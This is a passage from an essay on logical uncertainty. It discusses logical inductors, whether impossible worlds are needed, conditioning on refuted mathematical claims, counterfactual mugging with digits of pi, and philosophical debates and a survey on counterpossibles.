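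We can't fix this by calculating deadlines. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence, the deadline by which its price must be above 90 cents if the sentence is a theorem, the deadline for 99 cents, and so on. We could then search for a proof of the sentence while checking its price against each deadline in turn. If the sentence is a theorem, we will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the price will eventually miss a deadline. We could therefore find out whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do for every sentence.

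The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about, so it doesn't solve Savage's problem of weighing a calculation against the effort it takes.

In the comments under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield finds this last gap disappointing. He thinks one of the most interesting questions in the field is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, and that the answer often involves an analogy with something already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's inventors, replies that a logical inductor can use some analogies. If an efficient program lists pairs of hard sentences, and the two in each pair are usually both true or both false, the inductor will come to give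 them similar probabilities, unless there is a better way to predict one of them. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, doubts that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as two matching lists. This seems right, since hardly anyone who compares the Riemann hypothesis with a similar theorem could produce the next thousand comparisons.

### Whether the worlds do any work

The argument for taking the worlds seriously is that the theory needs them to define a loss. If a share were worth something only once somebody had proved its sentence, the shares of A and B that the trader bought for $5 would be worth nothing, even after the proof of "A or B". The market could then keep the two prices at 20 and 30 cents forever.

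In another case, the profit exists only in worlds that most mathematicians think are wrong about the ordinary numbers. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't refute the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so some plausible worlds mark that sentence true, and no published theorem will ever exclude them all. If the sentence's price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but each share is worth $1 in those worlds, so its plausible gains would have no limit. That counts as exploiting the market, even though the trader would never receive any money.

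The limiting price of this sentence must therefore be above zero. A logical inductor comes to price each claim of the form "there is no contradiction within so many steps" at nearly $1. But its price for the general claim of consistency stays below $1, because in some worlds a non-standard number encodes a contradiction. This result depends on the worlds. If we valued shares only by what is true of the ordinary numbers, or only by what somebody eventually proves, the trader would have lost its dollar.

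The opposite view is that the worlds are a bookkeeping device. The reasoner's prices on a given day needn't correspond to any weighting of the worlds. In one example, the reasoner hasn't yet learned by day 17 how "and" works for two sentences, and prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. The usual formula would make the conditional probability of "A and B" given B 1,200%. No weighting of plausible worlds produces these prices, because B is true in every plausible world where "A and B" is true. On any day, the algorithm also prices all but finitely many sentences at zero, so almost every sentence and its negation are both priced at zero.

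The reasoner doesn't have to imagine herself in any of these worlds either. To check a trader's budget, the program uses only the truth values a world assigns to the finitely many sentences that have come up so far. It doesn't have to work out what the next digit of pi would be if this one were odd, unless somebody has traded in a sentence about the next digit.

The word "world" is optional, because the same mathematics can be stated without it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines exploitation using "truth assignments" that are propositionally consistent with the published theorems, and describes the limiting prices as a probability distribution over consistent completions of the axioms. The paper also acknowledges that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent, which suggests that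 it does not simply rule out worlds and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

We can keep the trader's accounts without truth assignments by using an imaginary bank. The bank exchanges one share of A for one share of "A and B" plus one share of "A but not B", or the reverse. It pays $1 for a share in any tautology and nothing for a share in a refuted sentence. The trader who sold the two prg(7) shares owes one share of A and one of B. At the bank, this is the same as owing two shares of "A and B", one of "A but not B" and one of "B but not A". The two shares of "A and B" are worthless because the theorem refutes that sentence. A share in a tautology can be exchanged for a set of shares that includes the other two, so together they can't cost more than $1. The trader collected $1.40, so it is at least 40 cents ahead, as before.

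A defender of worlds can fairly reply that "A but not B" is a row of the truth table. But a row with two entries is much less than the LessWrong commenter wanted when asking what else is true in a world with a different pi. Logical induction needs a rule about which combinations of outcomes are still open. Such a rule meets the weak demand to name the alternatives, and logical induction shows that a substantial theory can be built on it.

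Logical induction doesn't support the claim that a credence is a weight on worlds, at least not while the bettor is still uncertain. A logical inductor's prices are guaranteed to be weights on consistent worlds only in the limit, and by then the price of "odd" is 0 or 1. While that price is still around 50 cents, the prices as a whole needn't be weights on any set of worlds.

### How much logic the worlds have to respect

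Suppose the worlds were less restricted, so that every truth assignment counted as plausible as long as it marked the published theorems true. After the theorem about prg(7), a plausible world could still mark "prg(7)=0", "prg(7)=1" and "they are not both true" all true. In that world, a trader that sold pairs would always be down 60 cents on each pair, so the reasoner could charge 70 cents for each sentence forever. Publishing a refutation of a sentence would make no difference, because a world could mark both the sentence and its negation true. The prices of published theorems would still have to approach $1, but there would be almost no other constraints on prices. Unrestricted sets of sentences cause the same difficulty for ordinary Dutch books.

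Logical induction could also have counted only worlds consistent with all of arithmetic. The wrong parity of the googolth digit would then be implausible from the first day, and a trader that happened to buy the right answer would immediately be ahead in every plausible world, though nobody could know it. The trading firm would also be unable to check its budgets, because no program can tell in general whether a truth assignment is consistent with arithmetic. A program can, however, use a truth table to check whether finitely many marks are propositionally consistent with finitely many theorems.

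Between these extremes, the exact choice matters less. For instance, we could require every world that marks "x + 0 = x for every number x" true to mark "5 + 0 = 5" true as well. Garrabrant and colleagues instead have the deductive process output the rules of logic for "every" along with the other theorems. Each instance of these rules removes the worlds that break it, so the same worlds are left in the end. Building more logic into the worlds is therefore much like outputting theorems sooner. It may change when a price becomes reasonable, but the limiting prices are coherent either way.

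We could require slightly less of the worlds. If they had to obey only the rules for "not" and "if", the deductive process could publish sentences such as "if A and B, then A" to rule out worlds that give sentences containing "and" the wrong truth values. But published theorems can't supply all the logic in this way. If the worlds didn't have to obey the rules for any logical word, publishing a theorem would fix the truth value of that theorem and no other sentence.

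Logical induction therefore needs some propositional logic from the start. Every tautology has to be true in its worlds, but the prices don't have to reflect that immediately. A reasoner can price a tautology with 300 letters at 50 cents today and still be a logical inductor, provided that she doesn't go on doing it forever. This avoids the objection that Seidenfeld and colleagues made to Garber, whose reasoner had to be certain of every tautology, however long.

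## Conditioning on false mathematics and asking what would have been true

A bettor who only wants to buy or sell a ticket on whether a digit of pi is odd needs only a price, here 50 cents. People who demand worlds with a different pi want her to answer harder questions, such as how probable P=NP is, given that the trillionth digit of pi is odd. P=NP, a claim about how quickly computers can solve problems, has no known link to the digits of pi.

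### After the digit turns out to be even

While she doesn't know the digit, she can answer the question from her credences. In the earlier example, her credence in "odd and P=NP" divided by her credence in "odd" came to 0.04, the same as her credence in P=NP alone. The calculation uses only her credences, so it works whatever the digit is.

People have calculated pi well beyond its trillionth digit, so she can look that digit up. If it is even, her credence in "odd" drops to 0, and so does her credence in "odd and P=NP". The ratio becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

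Logical inductors run into the same trouble once the price of "odd" is zero. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B if "A and B" has a lower price than B, and as $1 otherwise. Prices can't be negative, so if the price of B is zero, every sentence has a conditional price of $1 given B, including P=NP, its negation, "the digit is even" and 1 = 2.

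They admit that this rule is nonstandard and say they chose it because it makes their theorems easier to state and prove. Readers may ignore such cases, or justify the rule by the principle of explosion. That justification suits refuted conditions, but the algorithm also gives a price of zero to true sentences that haven't come up yet, and the rule treats those the same way.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory we get by adding B to the axioms. For example, a reasoner can start with prices based on logic alone and condition them on Peano arithmetic to get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. The result is useful if B is consistent with the axioms. If the axioms refute B, it still holds but guarantees nothing. Once the deductive process publishes the refutation, no plausible worlds are left in which a trader could be ahead,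 so no trader's plausible gains can grow after that day. No trader can therefore exploit the prices, whatever they are.

In *Counterpossibles in Science*, McLoone, Grützner and Stuart mention that one can also avoid 0/0 by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from ratios. The bettor could then simply state a probability of 0.04 for P=NP given "odd". But, as they say, this leaves open how she should arrive at the number.

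### Supposing what may be true and supposing what is false

Someone who is never completely certain of anything doesn't have to divide by zero. Suppose the bettor runs a program that gets the parity wrong once in a hundred runs, and it prints "even". Her credence in "odd" falls to 0.01 and her credence in "odd and P=NP" falls to 0.0004, so her credence in P=NP given "odd" is still 0.04.

However, if she now supposes that the digit is odd, she must conclude that the program made a mistake, because the printout says "even". If she instead asks what the program would have printed if the digit had been odd, the natural answer is "odd". Her remaining doubt lets her suppose something that may yet be true, but it doesn't help her reason about something she takes to be false.

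She could go back to the credences she had before running the program. She was then 99% confident that it would print "odd" if the digit was odd, which looks like the right answer. But her old credences leave out everything else she has learned since. She may also have looked up the next digit and found that it is odd. Her old credence in that was one half, and it isn't clear whether she should return to one half or keep what she has learned.

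Mathematicians face the same choice. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Soto, in *On the use of impossible worlds*, imagines asking a mathematician what would have happened if the theorem had been false. She answers that elliptic curves of a certain weird shape would exist. (An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation.)

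Before anyone had proved the theorem, she could have given this answer while thinking the theorem might be false. Then Andrew Wiles proved that there are no such curves. If she makes the same supposition today, she can still derive from it that the weird curves exist, but she can also derive from what she knows that they don't. To give her old answer, she has to set Wiles's result aside, and Soto thinks she is right to do so. She knows that 1 = 0 follows from the supposition, but she correctly assumes that the questioner would rather hear about the patterns that guided mathematicians before they had a proof.

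### Guessing a coin toss

We have to choose what to set aside in ordinary cases too. Suppose you guess heads and the coin lands tails. Most people say that if you had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails, because they hold the result of the toss fixed. But you could instead hold fixed that your guess and the result differ, and then the coin would have landed heads.

If the coin is fair and you guess at random, there are four equally likely combinations:

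| Guess | Coin | Guess and coin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | same | 1/4 |
| heads | tails | different | 1/4 |
| tails | heads | different | 1/4 |
| tails | tails | same | 1/4 |

These probabilities give no reason to prefer the usual answer. Whatever you guess, the chance of tails is one half, and so is the chance that the guess and the coin differ. Any two of the first three columns also determine the third, so we can't tell from the table that the coin is a basic fact and the difference a derived one.

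We prefer the usual answer because we know that the guess doesn't affect the coin. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal models, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here, arrows run from both the guess and the coin to whether the two differ, but no arrow runs from the guess to the coin. To find out what a different guess would have changed, we change the guess, follow the arrows from it, and leave everything else alone, so the coin stays tails.

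This model could be wrong. If you guess aloud before the toss, saying "tails" moves the air slightly differently from saying "heads", and that might affect how the coin lands. But whether it does is a question about physics, which we could in principle investigate by experiment.

We can ask the same question with the trillionth digit of pi and the digit after it in place of the guess and the coin. Suppose the trillionth is even and the next is odd. If the trillionth had been odd, would the next digit still have been odd, or would the two still have differed in parity, making the next digit even? Someone who hasn't looked up either digit gives each of the four combinations a probability of a quarter, as in the table, but here there are no causes to appeal to in choosing between the two answers.

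We could hold the simpler fact fixed, but which fact is simpler depends on our vocabulary. "The next digit is odd" seems simpler than "the next digit differs in parity from the trillionth". If we had a short word for a digit that differs in parity from the one before it, and no short word for "odd", the second claim would be simpler.

Another idea is to follow the order of calculation, changing the digit when a program finds it and seeing what changes afterwards. But different programs find the digits in different orders. Many methods produce the earlier digits on the way to a later one, while a formula for pi in base 16 gives a remote digit without the ones before it.

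Or we could add "the trillionth digit is odd" to Peano arithmetic and accept whatever then has a proof much shorter than any proof that the digit is even. This can't lead us to accept two opposite claims, because their short proofs would combine into a short proof that the digit isn't odd. But it often gives no answer. Calculating the next digit takes about as long as calculating the trillionth, so unless there is a shortcut, this method leaves the next digit undecided. It may well leave P=NP undecided too.

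None of these rules is as well established as causal models are for coins.

### A bet on what would have happened

Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* describes a bet that depends on such a rule. In the original version, Omega, a being who can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails.

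The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the $100. Paying gets you nothing now, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because that is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average.

Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Since 8 is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid if it was even. Nesov intends this case to refute the intuition that a coin could have landed the other way but a logical truth couldn't have been different.

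Suppose the bet is about the next digit of pi, which is 5. To decide whether to give you $10,000, Omega has to work out what you would have done if the digit had been even. Suppose also that you are a program that calculates the digit and pays only if the answer is "odd". If Omega runs you unchanged, you pay. But in Nesov's account, Omega first changes the program by replacing the result of the calculation with "even". The altered program doesn't pay, so you don't get the $10,000. The altered program is just a different program from yours and contains no contradiction.

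The best policy depends on how Omega runs this test:

| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd, Omega runs the program unchanged | Digit is odd, Omega changes the result to "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the calculation gives "odd" | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

If Omega runs the program unchanged, the best of the three policies is to pay only when the calculation gives "odd". This looks perverse, because Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, but the policy never costs anything and still wins the $10,000. If Omega changes the result of the calculation, the policy is no better than never paying, and someone who doesn't know the digit should choose to pay always.

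A commenter on the post concludes that there is "no objective answer" to what you would do if the 10,001st digit were even. Omega's answer must be more or less arbitrary and depends on how Omega works. But there is an objective answer to what you would do if somebody told you the digit was even, because we can find out by giving your program that message.

The commenter also asks what happens if Omega uses the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, so we have to say what you would do if 0 were odd. Nesov thinks this is harder but not different in kind. Your knowledge of the digit comes from a single procedure, so it is easy to see what to change. Knowledge of whether 1 is even affects far more of what you think, so changing it would be much more complicated.

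Another question in the discussion is what 13 × 3 is if 3 × 3 is 8. The answer depends on which calculation we change. In ordinary long multiplication, 3 × 3 supplies the last digit and 1 × 3 the first, so the answer is 38. In binary, no step uses 3 × 3, so the answer is still 39. Nesov replies by asking which "3 × 3" the question is about.

The commenter who denied that there was an objective answer later found a reason to pay that didn't require accepting that a logical truth could have been different. If your calculation gives "even", the digit may be even, or it may be odd and you may be the altered copy that Omega is testing. You can't tell which, so you should act as if you didn't know the digit. Both situations are consistent, and pi has the same digits in both, though in one of them somebody has tampered with a program.

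A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, raises a different objection. Suppose you verify the digit yourself before Omega asks for money. The commenter argues that if the digit is odd, it is undefined what you would have done after verifying that it was even, since any verification would have shown that it was odd. Omega could suppose that your verification malfunctioned, but then you would have to doubt your own mind.

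The post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, argues that anyone who bets on digits of pi is committed to paying. An artificial reasoner that can't calculate the millionth digit has to write a more powerful program to face Omega, and needs to decide only whether the program should pay when asked. Having it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is an excellent bet at a credence of one half. But when Omega asks for the money, the program may find it as obvious that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4, and it is still supposed to pay. The post concludes that such a reasoner seems to need an unchanging "logical prior", a set of initial credences in mathematical claims that it keeps using even after it has refuted some of those claims.

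*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that the program should not calculate certain things. It should pay Omega without using the digit, but it should calculate the digit if somebody offers an ordinary bet on it.

The reasoner that writes the program works from a credence of one half and a list of payoffs, so it doesn't need to imagine a different pi. But it can't write down those payoffs without knowing how Omega will test the program, and it can't work that out from its credence about the digit.

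### Whether all such conditionals are true

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose first half is impossible. Lewis's theory judges a counterfactual by the closest worlds where its first half is true. As *Williamson on Counterpossibles* explains, a counterpossible has no such worlds, so the theory makes it vacuously true whatever its second half is. "Every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room without unicorns in the same way. Sendłak (2019) lists Robert Stalnaker, Lewis and Timothy Williamson as defenders of this orthodox view, and Nolan and Priest among its opponents.

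A conditional price of $1 for every sentence is much like a convention Stalnaker adopted for probabilities in 1970, which gives everything a probability of 1 conditional on something impossible.

In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson gives the examples "if whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do." On the orthodox view, both are true because whales are mammals by nature and presumably couldn't have been fish, even though the two claims sound incompatible.

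Nolan's best-known example uses squaring the circle, the impossible task of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass. It seems true that sick children in the mountains of South America wouldn't have cared if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, and it seems false that they would have cared.

In *Counterpossibles* (2018), Williamson attributes such impressions to a rule of thumb. Roughly, when people accept "if A, then B", they reject "if A, then not B". This is usually reliable, but it fails when A is impossible, because then both conditionals are true.

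The two sides also disagree about arithmetic. In an example from *Williamson on counterpossibles*, someone answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7 but mistakenly believes that he answered "13". Opponents of the orthodox view say that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum wrong, because he answered "11". Williamson replies that such examples tend to fail when we think them through. If 5 + 7 were 13, we could subtract 1 from both sides twelve times and get 0 = 1, so if he gave 0 right answers, he also gave 1.

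As with the supposition that 7 = 11, the answer depends on how much arithmetic we keep. The person asking probably wanted us to change one sum and compare the result with what he wrote. She can fairly say his answer was wrong either way, though she has no general rule for when to stop subtracting.

Opponents of the orthodox view usually add impossible worlds to Lewis's theory and still look for the closest world. In the closest world where Hobbes squares the circle, the children are still sick and take no interest in geometry. Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, argues that this gives wrong answers if every impossible world must contain either each sentence or its negation. His examples include conditionals about intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "A or not A" for every claim A but still forbids contradictions. An inconsistent world of this kind either contains both a sentence and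 its negation or gets the rules for "and" wrong. Intuitionistic logic allows neither, so we can't use these worlds to work out what would follow if it were correct. Bjerring thinks the most promising alternative is to use worlds that obey a non-classical logic.

Even with suitable impossible worlds, we don't know which one is closest. The trillionth digit could be odd in a world where the next digit is odd, as it actually is, or in one where the two digits differ in parity, as they actually do. Bjerring relies on an intuitive grasp of closeness, which is good enough for the example of the sick children but doesn't help us choose between these two worlds.

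### An experiment with fractional rabbits

McLoone, Grützner and Stuart wanted to know whether scientists really treat impossible conditions in the way that the orthodox view's opponents claim. They surveyed 86 people with training in biology, half of whom had a PhD in the subject. The survey used the logistic equation, a standard model of how a population grows:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Here N is the size of the population, r its rate of growth, and K the largest population that the habitat can support. The equation treats N as continuous, so it allows 12.7 rabbits, although living rabbits come only in whole numbers. The researchers explained the difference between breaking the laws of nature and being metaphysically impossible, which means impossible whatever the laws are. They asked which applied to fractional rabbits, and then whether two statements were true:

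- If some rabbits satisfied the assumptions of the equation, their number would eventually equal K.
- If some rabbits satisfied the assumptions of the equation, they would eventually go extinct.

Of the 76 people who judged the statement about K, 51 said it was true, and of the 68 who judged the one about extinction, 54 said it was false. On the orthodox view, both statements are true if fractional rabbits are metaphysically impossible. But when people explained their answers, they generally appealed to the mathematics of the model, and nobody said a statement was true because its first half was impossible. McLoone and colleagues also found no significant link between whether people thought fractional rabbits were possible and how they answered about extinction.

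The researchers' marking is open to question. People who thought the population would approach K without ever reaching it were right, but the researchers say they had misunderstood the mathematics. If K is 1,000, r is 1 and there are 100 rabbits at the start, the equation gives about 999.6 rabbits after ten units of time, and the number never reaches 1,000. This may help explain why 18 of the 38 people with PhDs rejected the statement about K. It also supports the main finding, since these people followed the mathematics more closely than the researchers did.

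A more serious limitation is that 35 of the 69 people who classified fractional rabbits thought them metaphysically possible, so for them the two statements were ordinary counterfactuals. In such a small sample, finding no significant difference is also only weak evidence that people treat possible and impossible conditions alike.

*The counterpossibles of science* replies to arguments of this kind that a conditional can be informative even if it is vacuously true. It discusses the theory of computation, where people work out what follows from a condition and disregard the fact that it is impossible. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If one could, another program could tell which sentences of arithmetic are theorems. The useful part of this can be stated without supposing anything impossible: a sentence is a theorem exactly when a program that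 searches for its proof eventually stops.

The biologists' statements can likewise be rephrased as claims about the solutions of an equation, but only because the equation is consistent. McLoone and colleagues account for their results with impossible worlds that obey all of logic and mathematics, and they say they offer no guidance on mathematically impossible conditions. We can therefore learn little from their results about rabbits about what would follow if a digit of pi were different.

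### Counterfactuals as coarse descriptions

Soto thinks that counterfactuals about mathematics and about the physical world serve the same purpose. Suppose a scientist has often seen one arrangement of molecules, A, turn into another, B, within five seconds. Someone shows her an empty box and asks what it would contain in five seconds if it contained A now. She knows the box is empty, but by answering "B" she can share a pattern she has noticed. In Soto's view, the mathematician who talks about weird elliptic curves is doing the same thing.

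Soto also denies that there is a sharp boundary between what is possible and what isn't. A person can do half of a calculation in her head and the other half on a calculator. It is hard to say where thinking stops and observing starts, or why pressing a key should be so different from lifting the lid of a box.

A related view is that we see alternatives only because our descriptions are coarse. From high above, a motorway junction looks like a single road where any car could go left or right. Closer up, we see separate lanes, and a car in the right-hand lane can only go right. Similarly, we may say that a deterministic program could have printed something else, but on closer inspection, a different output would have required a different program, a different input or a faulty machine.

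This explains why both printouts seem possible to someone who hasn't done the calculation. (If a coin toss involves real chance, though, its alternatives aren't just a result of coarse description.) If we look closer at the coin toss, we find slightly different starting conditions, some of which lead to tails. The cases we find for the digit involve people who looked up the wrong position, altered programs, and misprints, but the trillionth digit of pi is the same in all of them.

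Alternatives like these are enough for many purposes. Nesov points out that we could treat the position of the digit as random, which makes his bet much like the coin toss. The altered copy of a program requires only a world where somebody has tampered with it. But these alternatives don't help someone who asks whether P=NP would have been true if the trillionth digit itself had been odd. We can tell her how probable she thought P=NP was, conditional on the digit being odd, before she looked it up. If that isn't what she wants to know, it is hard to say what would count as an answer.

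People use probabilities to bet, to suppose that something is true, and to reason about what would have been true, and only the last of these needs more than credences. The bettor can price a ticket on "odd" using only her credence that the digit is odd. She can also suppose that the digit is odd, as long as she hasn't ruled it out, because she can calculate her conditional credences as ratios of the credences she already has. But to say what would have been true if a digit she knows had been different, she also has to decide what to hold fixed. Impossible worlds don't settle this, because there is one for each decision she could make.
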